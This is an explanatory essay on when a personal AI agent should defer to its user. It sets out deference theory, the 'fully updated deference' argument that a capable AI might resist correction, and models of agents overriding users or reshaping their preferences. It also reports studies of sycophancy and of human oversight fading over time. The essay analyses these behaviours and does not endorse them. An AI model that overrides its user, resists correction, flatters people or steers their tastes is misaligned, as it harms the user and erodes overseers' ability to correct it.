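Suppose the agent tracks only spiciness, and the menu has a mild, a medium and a hot dish. Under that model, the hot dish is best if Dana likes spice and the mild one is best if she dislikes it, so the medium dish is never the best choice. If she orders it because it is the vegetarian one, the agent has evidence that she cares about something it doesn't track. When spiciness can't explain too many of her orders, the agent concludes that its model is inadequate and obeys her from then on. In the simulations,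 this raised the value the agent delivered when its model was missing features, and it did no harm when none were missing.

But the check would miss Dana's change of diet, because the agent runs it once, at the start, and she stops eating meat months later. Running it again wouldn't help, because it considers each order separately, and a vegetarian lunch makes sense for someone who likes vegetarian food. It would still miss that no single set of preferences is a good explanation for sixty meat orders followed by vegetarian ones.

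The model does not allow for such a sequence because it defines θ as a set of "static reward parameters". In the version where Dana places her own orders and gets 10% of them wrong, sixty meat orders followed by five vegetarian ones would force the agent to treat the five as slips, although five slips in a row would happen only about once in 100,000 tries.

An agent with a fixed θ gives zero probability to a change, so no number of vegetarian orders can lead it to conclude that Dana has changed. After sixty of them, it would believe that one of the two runs of sixty consisted entirely of mistakes, but it would be undecided about which one.

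The theorem's guarantee fails badly here. Before the change, the learning agent scores 2 points more per lunch than an obedient one. After it, the learning agent orders meat every day and scores −10 per lunch, while the obedient one still averages 8. The learning agent is now 18 points worse per lunch, nine times its earlier lead.

The fix is to let θ change over time, as the lunch forecast that allowed for sudden change did, which fits the advice to prefer a richer model. The agent also keeps deferring to some extent, because its confidence decays whenever it hears nothing. Suppose an agent knows for certain that Dana wants meat today, thinks there is a 1-in-500 chance before each lunch that she will switch to vegetarian food, and learns nothing from her silence. After 26 lunches, the chance that she has switched passes 5%, and by the earlier calculation asking her becomes worthwhile again.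 The agent would check with her about every five weeks for as long as it worked for her.

### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty about a person's wishes may secure an agent's deference only for a while. This objection came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its target was the research programme of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the papers on the off switch and on obedience. The objection goes by the name "fully updated deference", and for a personal agent it has five premises:

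1. The agent's goal is to give its user what the user values, and it is unsure what that is.
2. The agent defers because the user's response contains information it lacks.
3. The user's other behaviour contains information of the same kind, so the agent can also learn by observing.
4. Once more evidence is no longer worth the cost of getting it, the agent acts on its best estimate.
5. The estimate depends on a rule, chosen by the designers, for inferring what people value from what they do. If the rule is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too, and more behaviour won't correct it.

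If all five hold and the rule is wrong, the agent ends up mistaken and has no reason of its own to defer. In the original argument, a very capable AI would also foresee this and resist correction from the start, so that it could later act on its final estimate. This further step matters much less for an agent that orders lunch, and the objection has force without it.

The third premise is easy to accept for a personal agent, which can learn from an inbox, a calendar and years of purchases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name it as an important limitation of their result, which assumes that the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They write that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

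Russell and Yudkowsky debated the objection in Alexander (2022), *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Russell replies that a well-informed agent has little need to defer. If its picture of someone's values is slightly off, so that they get 99.9% of what a perfect agent would have achieved, they are probably still far better off than on their own. While the agent is unsure, it will act cautiously and ask permission. It can become certain of something terrible only if its designers initially gave the truth a probability of zero, which he thinks they should never do.

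Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating long before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort. Dana's agent stopped when it was 95% certain. Alexander declined to judge between them, but concluded that they disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct.

Russell objected that an AI would need absurd starting beliefs to become convinced that people want the universe filled with paperclips. It is hard to settle whether a superhuman machine would start with beliefs that rule out what people actually want, but it is easy to see how a personal agent could. A common simplifying assumption is that the user's preferences, θ, are fixed. An agent built on that assumption gives zero probability to the user's preferences changing, which happens all the time.

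An agent with the wrong rule can also explain corrections away. Suppose Dana's agent has seen her start three diets and drop each one within a week, and has learned to ignore what she says about food on a Monday. When she writes "vegetarian from now on" one Monday, the agent takes it as another passing diet and changes nothing. When she complains on Tuesday, the agent discounts that too, since she also complained during the earlier diets. It interprets each protest using the same rule that caused the problem. The agent might be right that this diet won't last. The failure is hard to spot because an agent that correctly discounts a passing diet behaves just like one that wrongly discounts a lasting change.

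A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post identifies much the same problem. The commenter argues that irrational users are mostly not a problem if the agent knows exactly how they are irrational, and that the harm comes from a wrong model of how people's actions relate to their values. It would be hard for an agent to learn exactly how its user is irrational from everyday choices such as lunch orders.

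Freedman and Gleave are less worried about how serious these failures would be. In the variants they studied, agents that fell short of full deference typically paused, waited for more information or became more cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had just rejected. Dana's agent does worse in the 72% example because it treats her refusal as a probable mistake.

Even when the agent's estimate is correct, Russell's reply leaves out the value Dana may place on having her decision respected. In all these models, only the lunch has value, and an order is only evidence about which lunch is best. Suppose Dana does value having her decision respected, and the agent adds a bonus for following her order. Overriding her can improve the lunch by at most 20, from −10 to +10. If the bonus is above 20, the agent always obeys. If it is smaller, the agent overrides her once it is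 confident enough. Learning more about Dana can therefore lead the agent to override an instruction it treats as strong evidence, but not one it treats as binding.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. But a personal agent may have read thousands of emails that its user has forgotten, while only the user knows that she gave up meat this morning. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when each side has only part of the information.

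In their main example, an agent has written code to delete some of the user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is the old or the new version, and the agent knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. Each combination is equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
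| New system | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks but can't tell her which type of code it has. She is better off refusing on the old system, because the code might crash her computer, and approving on the new one. Always asking gives an average payoff of 1. The agent can raise this to 1.75 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, because the worst legacy code can do is fail harmlessly. So even an agent that shares all its user's goals, and works for someone who never makes a mistake, can have a reason not to ask.

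Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is one of the best policies if the agent knows nothing relevant that the user doesn't, and that never asking is one of the best if the user knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. Between these extremes, the agent can ask less when the user knows more. In a variant of the example, the user learns her exact version number instead of just its first digit. The average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33, but the agent asks in fewer cases.

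An agent that always defers can achieve the best result if it can tell the user everything it has observed when it asks. In the file example, telling the user which type of code it is raises the average to 2, higher than either policy above. This is a reason for a personal agent to include what it knows in its questions, such as "Your usual chicken place has raised its prices by $4. Order anyway?" However, the theory assumes such messages take no effort, and a user who had to read everything the agent had learned would soon stop reading.

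### Language models do not do this arithmetic

The agents in these theorems hold explicit probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected value. Neth concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. A language model might still behave as if it followed one, and researchers can test whether it does.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, most of them small, on a choice much like the one Dana's agent faces. For each of 2,291 multiple-choice questions, a model could answer by itself or give up points to use an expert's answer. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the number of points deducted for a consultation.

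All seven models asked for help more often on questions where they were less confident, as the theory predicts, but they responded weakly or wrongly to everything else. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests for help by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual change ranged from a 4-point fall to a 6-point rise. A small penalty for asking made four of the models ask more often. At the highest penalty, a correct answer from the expert scored less than the model's own wrong answer, yet the models still asked between 21% and 94% of the time.

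The models struggle partly because they have trouble combining the numbers. In a numerical version of the task, the seven models picked the better option 58.5% to 69.0% of the time when given the accuracy and the costs. When the prompt also gave the expected score of each option, they did so 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. Because the experts were answering exam questions rather than stating their own wishes, these results are weak evidence of how often a personal agent would interrupt its user. But they do suggest that a language model can't be relied on to stop asking at exactly 95%.

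*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of a personal agent. It tested seven agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a log of 3,051 things that its fictional owner, Jordan Avery, had done. The 130 requests left out some details that an agent could work out from the log, such as Jordan's usual restaurant, and others that it had to ask about, such as how many people were coming tomorrow. Another language model played Jordan and answered only what the agent asked.

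The agents asked far too rarely. Each request depended on an average of 0.89 details that only Jordan could supply, but the agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 times per request. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, obtained 44% of those details. One agent was told to book a round trip but given no dates, and it accepted the dates the app had already filled in. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered whether to ask and then justified guessing instead.

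Ning and colleagues varied how much of the log the agents could see, and the agents asked fewer questions when they saw more. This was partly an improvement, because they stopped asking for information already in the log. But they got no better at asking for details the log didn't contain, and sometimes got worse. As Qwen3.8-27B saw more history, the share of these missing details it obtained fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, a loss of about 14 out of 116.

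This is the closest thing to direct evidence that a language-model agent defers less when it knows more about its user, but it doesn't quite match the theory. An ideal agent skips a question because the user's history has made it confident of the answer. Jordan's history didn't show how many people were coming to dinner, so the agents had no good reason to be confident. They seem to have treated a detailed history as a complete one. The evidence also covers only one fictional user, and the researchers report the size of the drop for only one model.

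A language model may defer more out of trained habit than out of doubt. The agent in *The Oversight Game* (2025), for example, learns from rewards when to act and when to ask, and its incentive to accept oversight doesn't depend on uncertainty about what the human wants. Such a habit need not weaken as the agent gets to know its user, so an agent trained well to obey clear instructions could still obey them after years of use. But training can also leave an agent with bad habits, such as guessing, that persist however uncertain it is.

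Developers can also train language models to behave more like the theory. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a small Gemma model that recommends one of three flights after seeing a simulated user's earlier choices. Without special training, it agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as random guessing would. Training on the user's true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the ideal assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. But each user's preferences stayed the same throughout, so the training gave the model no practice with users whose preferences change.

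Another approach is to have a separate procedure, rather than the model, decide when to ask. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimated how likely each possible user intent was and how the user might answer a given question. The procedure then calculated how much the answer would improve the final choice, subtracted a penalty for asking, and asked the question only if the result was positive. Across four tasks, including flight recommendations and online shopping, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The calculation is the same as the one for Dana's lunch and has the same weakness. If the model's estimates came from an outdated profile, the procedure would value a question at less than 0.5, and the agent would order the chicken without asking.

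## How the agent's own choices shape the user and the evidence

The earlier calculations treated Dana's lunches as a record of what she wanted, but the lunches also depended on her agent, which chose which dishes to show her, what to order when she wasn't looking, and when to ask. If an agent offers only what its user model predicts the user will like, the user's choices will seem to confirm the model. The user's tastes may also move towards whatever the agent keeps offering. And a user who trusts the agent checks its work less, so it receives fewer corrections. Each of these is a feedback loop, in which the agent's actions change the evidence or the person in a way that makes the agent more likely to act the same way again.

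### Picking from the agent's list

In her first three months, Dana picked a meat dish from the agent's list on sixty mornings. How much we can learn from those choices depends on what else was on the list.

If every dish contained meat, she would have picked meat sixty times whether she loved it or would rather have had lentils. Bayes' rule compares two possibilities by how probable each makes the evidence, and here both make it certain:

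$$\frac{P(\text{60 meat picks} \mid \text{wants meat})}{P(\text{60 meat picks} \mid \text{wants vegetarian})} = \frac{1^{60}}{1^{60}} = 1$$

An agent that began with no opinion should still put the chance that she wants meat at 50%, but the rule that only counts lunches gives 98%.

Now suppose that the agent had put a vegetarian dish on six of the 60 lists, and that Dana picks the kind she doesn't want 10% of the time. If she chose meat all six times, each choice would multiply the odds that she wants meat by nine, and the six together would multiply them by about 530,000. Those six choices would be enough to tell which she wants, and the other 54 lunches would add nothing because their lists had no vegetarian dish. So an agent should record what it offered along with what the user picked, and should sometimes offer something its model doesn't rank highly. This is easy when the agent shows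 a list. It is harder once the agent orders without asking, because it can then test a vegetarian lunch only by buying one.

Dana can also ask for something that isn't on the list, as she did when she swapped five lunches in a row. But swapping takes effort. If she wants a vegetarian lunch every day but swaps only one day in five, an agent that counts the lunches she didn't swap as her choices will conclude that she wants meat 80% of the time.

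The loop can even lead the agent to infer a preference that the user doesn't have. Suppose Dana doesn't care what she eats. The agent starts with a 50% estimate for meat, orders meat with a probability equal to its current estimate, and counts each lunch she accepts as evidence. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The estimate eventually settles, but is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. One indifferent user could end up with a profile as a committed meat-eater and another as a near-vegetarian, mostly because of luck in the first few lunches.

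The same could happen with spending. In Priyanshu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave wealthy users lists of expensive flights when they asked for the cheapest one. If those users had bought from the lists, each purchase would have looked like evidence that they didn't mind paying more.

### When changing the user pays

Offering Dana a vegetarian dish would help show what she wants now, but not whether she wants it because of the agent. People often come to like what they are used to, and an agent that orders Dana's lunch every day has a lot of control over that.

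Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. The standard model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a function *T* that gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function *R* that scores every step. The dynamic-reward version lets the person behind the scores change:

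$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Θ is the set of the user's possible "cognitive states". Each state θ includes everything that affects how the user judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function. *T* now gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next θ, so one action can change both the situation and how the user judges actions. In the work on obedient robots, θ was fixed and the robot had to discover it, but here the agent can change it. Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows all of this perfectly, so the problems that follow don't come from ignorance.

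Say that Dana has just become a vegetarian, but the vegetarian food near her office is poor. She values a vegetarian lunch at 4 and a meat one at −10. If the agent orders meat five days running, perhaps telling her that nothing else was available, she slips back into her old habit. From then on, she values meat at 10 and vegetarian food at −10. The total score, with Dana judging each lunch on the day she eats it, depends on how long the agent has:

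| Lunches | Order vegetarian throughout | Push her back to meat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 17 | 68 | 70 |
| 60 | 240 | 500 |

Over two weeks, the agent does better if it leaves Dana's diet alone, but from the 17th lunch on, changing her tastes works out better because she is easier to please once she likes chicken.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who has two possible states and can change permanently from one to the other. If the average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, an agent that maximises this kind of score and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

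Planning over a shorter period doesn't always help. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps serving clickbait, because clickbait gets attention immediately and loses people's trust only later. These problems first came up with recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see. Researchers argued that a recommender built to satisfy its users' future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. YouTube explored planning further ahead, partly to avoid clickbait.

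The incentive exists only if the agent's training rewards it for how users respond over time. Training on ratings, purchases or continued use comes closer to this than training only on whether the agent completed each task.

### Eight ways to keep score

One possible remedy is to change whose judgement counts. The score in the lunch example is the real-time objective:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

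There are *H* steps, and each term scores one of them. The agent takes action *a* in state *s*, which leads to the next state, and the user's cognitive state θ at that moment judges the result. Using the starting state throughout gives the initial objective, and using the state at the end gives the final one. Carroll and colleagues compare these with five others:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the agent does or may do | Where it fails |
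| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Dana's at each lunch | Pushes her towards meat if it has 17 lunches or more | Favours making the user easier to please |
| Final | Dana's at the end | Pushes her as soon as it has time to succeed | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial | Dana's at the start | Keeps ordering vegetarian food | Locks her in if she changes her mind |
| Natural shifts | Dana's as she would have been without the agent | Follows changes she would have made anyway | Can't aim to help her improve beyond them |
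| Constrained real-time | Dana's at each lunch | Serves her current taste without affecting how it develops | May rule out almost everything |
| Myopic | Dana's at the next lunch only | Doesn't push, because the first meat lunch scores −10 | Can't plan, and still serves clickbait |
| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Someone has to decide which set is right |
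| ParetoUD | Every Dana she could become | Only what none of them would rate below doing nothing | Often leaves only doing nothing |

The initial objective protects Dana from the push towards meat, but if she goes back to meat of her own accord, the agent will keep ordering lentils or try to convert her again. The objective can also change people from how they were at the start. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

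Updating the agent's picture of the user may not help either. In another example, an agent can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects beforehand but wants more of the same afterwards, so if the agent asked him again, he would approve of what it had done. Similarly, a memory system that rewrote Dana's profile every night would accurately record a taste the agent had given her.

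The final objective is similar to the one companies commonly use to train chatbots, since human raters judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this creates an incentive for a model to win raters over by flattering them or hiding information.

They propose ParetoUD, which avoids harming any version of the user. With the numbers above, though, the vegetarian Dana would object to meat and the meat-eating Dana would object to lentils, so the agent couldn't order anything.

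Natural shifts is a sensible compromise, but it requires an estimate of how Dana would have changed without the agent, and her record of unaided choices ends when she starts using it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) raises the same difficulty for whole populations. Once AI systems shape people's decisions, researchers may have no AI-free behaviour left for comparison.

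These toy examples can show that an objective sometimes fails, but not how often. They also leave out what separates good influence from bad. If the five unpleasant lunches were instead the first five sessions of an exercise programme Dana had asked for help with, the numbers could be identical, but the agent would be doing its job. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective, and philosophers disagree about which of a person's preferences should count.

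### An agent that pulls its user towards the past

An agent can hold someone back even if nothing rewards it for doing so. In a model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a user's values *V* respond to two pulls. One comes from *E*, the values that would serve the user best in current circumstances. The other comes from *M*, the agent's picture of the user, which is always slightly out of date:

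$$\dot{V} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot{M} = \lambda(V - M)$$

The dots mean rates of change. The number *w* sets how fast the user adapts to circumstances, λ sets how fast the agent learns about the user, and α sets how strongly the agent draws the user towards its picture of them. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but it measures the agent's influence on the user.

If circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, the user ends up trailing them by a constant distance:

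$$\text{user's lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \text{gap between user and agent} = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

With *w* at 0.05 and *v* at 0.002, the default values in the paper's simulations, the equations give:

| Agent's influence (α) | Agent's learning rate (λ) | User's lag | Gap between user and agent | Steps to get halfway to new circumstances after a sudden change |
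| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 27 |

In Theorem 4.1, Tomašev and colleagues prove that, for one user and one agent under steady change, total error always rises with the amount of influence, α. Total error is a weighted average of the user's squared lag and the agent's, where the weight is the probability that the user relies on the agent. More influence lengthens both lags. It doesn't reduce the user's reliance on the agent, because in the model reliance depends only on the gap between user and agent, which α doesn't affect. The best amount of influence is therefore as close to zero as possible.

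The table also shows why a user might not notice the lag. When α rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the user's lag triples, but the gap between user and agent stays at 0.02. The agent seems to understand the user as well as ever because they have fallen behind together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions that the agent can only pull the user towards the past and that *E* is by definition the right place to be. If the agent could also tell the user about something new, its influence might shorten the lag. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that circumstances can change for the worse, for instance when a society's protection of human rights erodes, and that holding on to older values would then be useful. The model is not supported by data from real users. The "lock-in" is also less permanent than it sounds, because in these equations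 the user always recovers from a single sudden change, although recovery can take a long time.

Faster learning by the agent offsets much of the harm. The extra lag depends on α, the strength of the agent's influence, divided by λ, its learning rate, so learning five times as fast cancels out five times as much influence. In simulations of 1,000 users and their agents, recovery from sudden change became much slower when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, and faster learning greatly reduced the delay. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updates could make an agent swing back and forth. For example, after Dana spends one week having lunch with a vegetarian friend, her agent might conclude that she has become a vegetarian too.

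Faster learning works in this model because the agent only pulls the user back towards their past self, while circumstances keep changing them. It wouldn't help Bob, who would return to his old self if the agent left him alone. The agent keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and one that learned faster would only detect sooner that he now wants them.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, is more optimistic and argues that developers can manage lock-in by keeping personalisation within universal safety limits. But an agent that kept Dana on last year's diet probably wouldn't breach any safety limit. Gârbacea also rightly points out that a model trained on everyone's averaged preferences spreads the majority's norms, so an impersonal agent would influence people too.

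### Agents that agree with the people they know

An agent could help its user out of a rut by sometimes telling them they are wrong. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) from MIT and Penn State tested whether models do this less when they have information about the user. The researchers had 38 US college students use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student made an average of 90 queries, producing about 34,000 tokens of conversation.

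The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person telling the story was in the wrong. Each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a short profile drawn from those conversations:

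| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversations (percentage points) | Change with a profile (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The changes are estimates from a regression that controlled for the students' gender and politics. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

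For three of the models, a short profile had a far larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it was based on. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information about the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, which had no information about the user, also raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

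The study is often relevant to claims about long use, but it only compared replies with and without two weeks of context. It did not track whether sycophancy grew during those weeks. All five models tested are older than the leading models of late 2026, and the newest of them, GPT-5.1, didn't become significantly more sycophantic with either kind of context.

In a second test, two of the models explained US policies on ten political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Having the conversations made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views, on a four-point scale, than when it had inferred nothing.

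In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that people who outsource their thinking to a model may end up in an echo chamber they can't escape. That is plausible, especially since agents also save users' claims to memory and repeat them later. But the researchers measured how the models adapted to the students, not whether the students' views changed. There is better evidence for the more general claim that AI can change people's minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

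### Fewer checks, fewer corrections

When Dana checks less of her agent's work, its recorded success rate rises even if the work doesn't improve. Suppose it answers 100 routine emails a month and gets ten wrong. If she reads every reply, she corrects ten, and the agent records a success rate of 90%. If she reads one in five, she corrects about two. An agent that treats silence as approval will then record a success rate of about 98%, which is above the 95% confidence at which it stopped asking about lunch. It asks less and she sees fewer mistakes, which gives them both more reason to continue without asking or checking.

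The agent could avoid this by counting only the replies Dana read, where two corrections out of twenty gives 90% again. An outcome is evidence of what she wants only if she had a real chance to choose something else, which a list containing only meat doesn't give her. But an agent often can't tell whether she read a reply carefully, glanced at it or never opened it.

The best data on whether people check their agents less over time comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching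 and stepping in when needed. That may be right, although people who trusted the agent from the start were probably more likely to reach 750 sessions. Interruptions also work only for problems that the user notices in time, and few people will watch an agent do routine tasks such as ordering lunch.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's first reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that people had got used to approving, but they can't rule out that the AI's code improved.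 The drop in comments fits both explanations, because reviewers have less to say when they approve code than when they ask for changes.

People who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its other actions without close review. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. In 80 of the 290 reports studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

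Attention can fade within a single session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and researchers replaced one of its permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Still, Anthropic also found that users approved 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so people do push back when a request gives them something substantial to consider.

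The automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and it doesn't get tired. But it screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Ordering a chicken lunch for Dana, who has stopped eating meat, is none of these, so only she could tell the agent it was a mistake.

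## What guardianship and power-of-attorney law tells a proxy to follow

Long before AI agents existed, courts and legislatures had to decide what people should do when they act for someone whose wishes they only partly know. A legal proxy is a person authorised by law to decide for another. A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises someone else, whom the law also calls an agent, to act for them. The principal chooses the agent, sets the limits and can take the authority back. In a guardianship, a judge appoints someone to decide for an adult who can no longer make some or all of their own decisions, even if the adult objects.

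Setting up a personal agent is much more like signing a power of attorney than being placed under guardianship. Dana chose her lunch agent, and no judge found her unable to make her own decisions. But guardianship law is relevant too, because guardians often have to infer from scattered evidence what someone would want, and lawyers have argued at length about how much they may infer.

### Expectations the agent actually knows

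In the United States, each state writes its own power-of-attorney law, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafts uniform acts that states can adopt. Section 114 of its *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) gives every agent three duties that the power-of-attorney document can't remove. The agent must act in good faith, stay within the authority the principal granted, and follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them. The agent follows the principal's best interest only when those expectations aren't known. The West Virginia Legislature's *Agent's duties* sets the same order of priority.

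The order matters when an expectation looks unwise. The Act's official comment describes a principal who wants to invest in the agent's business to help the agent's family. Someone who looked only at the principal's finances might object. The comment advises the principal to state the wish in the power of attorney, so that nobody later mistakes the investment for self-dealing.

"Actually known" is a narrow test, and it leaves unclear whether inferred preferences count. An agent that has read Alex's old bookings knows that Alex usually flies business class. It is harder to say whether the agent also knows that Alex expects to fly business class next week. In *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, Whitton (2013), who was the Act's official reporter, lists this kind of question among those the Act leaves unanswered. An agent may need specific instructions, or the principal's general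 values and preferences may be enough.

On the narrower reading, a pattern of past choices is evidence of what Alex expects but not knowledge of it, so an agent with nothing else to go on should do what is best for Alex. On the broader reading, a long and consistent pattern could count as knowledge. Neither reading justifies picking business class after Alex has asked for the cheapest fare, because the request is the expectation the agent actually knows.

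A prediction isn't knowledge, even when its probability is high. After Dana's five vegetarian lunches, her agent put the chance of meat at 91% based on its own assumptions about how to weigh old lunches, which Dana had told it nothing about.

The test is also hard to apply to software. Suppose Dana's message "vegetarian from now on" is stored, but the memory system doesn't retrieve it when the agent places the order. A human agent who had honestly forgotten the message might claim not to have known. That excuse seems much weaker for a company whose servers still hold her exact words, but the Act doesn't address the question.

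Written expectations can go out of date as a family changes. In one of Whitton's examples, Douglas names his wife as his agent and wants her to be able to give money to their three children as their needs change. The couple have already paid towards one child's house, another's law degree and the third's legal bills. His lawyer leaves his expectations out of the document because a list could leave them "frozen in time" and his wife knows how the two of them decide. But Douglas has also named his eldest son as the backup agent, and the son doesn't know what his parents gave his siblings or why. The wife's shared experience with Douglas can keep up with changes in the family, but it won't pass to the son as a written list would.

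### Deciding as the adult would

A 1997 uniform guardianship act required guardians to consider the adult's expressed desires and values, and to act "at all times" in the adult's best interest. It gave no rule for when these conflict. *Surrogate Decision-Making Standards for Guardians* (Whitton and Frolik, 2012) illustrates the problem with Esther, a widow who gives large sums to protect endangered species and has often told her niece Helen that she would rather do this than leave a large estate. After a stroke impairs Esther's thinking, Helen becomes her guardian. If the gifts continue, Esther will probably have to leave home for assisted living, which she could afford. Under the 1997 wording, Helen might well stop the gifts.

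A 2017 uniform act put the adult's likely decision first. In the Kansas version, published by the Kansas Secretary of State, a guardian must make the decision they reasonably believe the adult would make if able, unless it would "unreasonably harm or endanger" the adult's welfare or their personal or financial interests. The guardian turns to the adult's best interest only in that case or if there is no reasonable way to tell what the adult would decide.

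Helen would therefore start from what Esther would do, which is to keep giving. She would then ask whether the move to assisted living is an unreasonable harm. The National Guardianship Association's standards use a similar test, "substantial harm". Whitton and Frolik think the move falls short of that because Esther would still receive adequate care. A judge who thought staying at home mattered more might disagree.

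Guardians must consider evidence that they know or could reasonably find out, which is more than section 114 asks of an agent. In Kansas this includes the adult's previous and current directions, opinions, values and actions, which the statute doesn't rank. *The UPC Substituted Judgment/Best Interest Standard for Guardian Decisions* (Frolik and Whitton, 2012) had proposed that a guardian follow the adult's reasonable directions, expressed desires and opinions first, and turn to general statements and past actions only if there were none. The unranked list may suit an adult who no longer understands the choice, since an old habit could then be better evidence than a confused remark. For a personal agent, the ranking is the better model. As soon as Dana wrote "vegetarian from now on", that direction would override her past meat lunches, however many there were.

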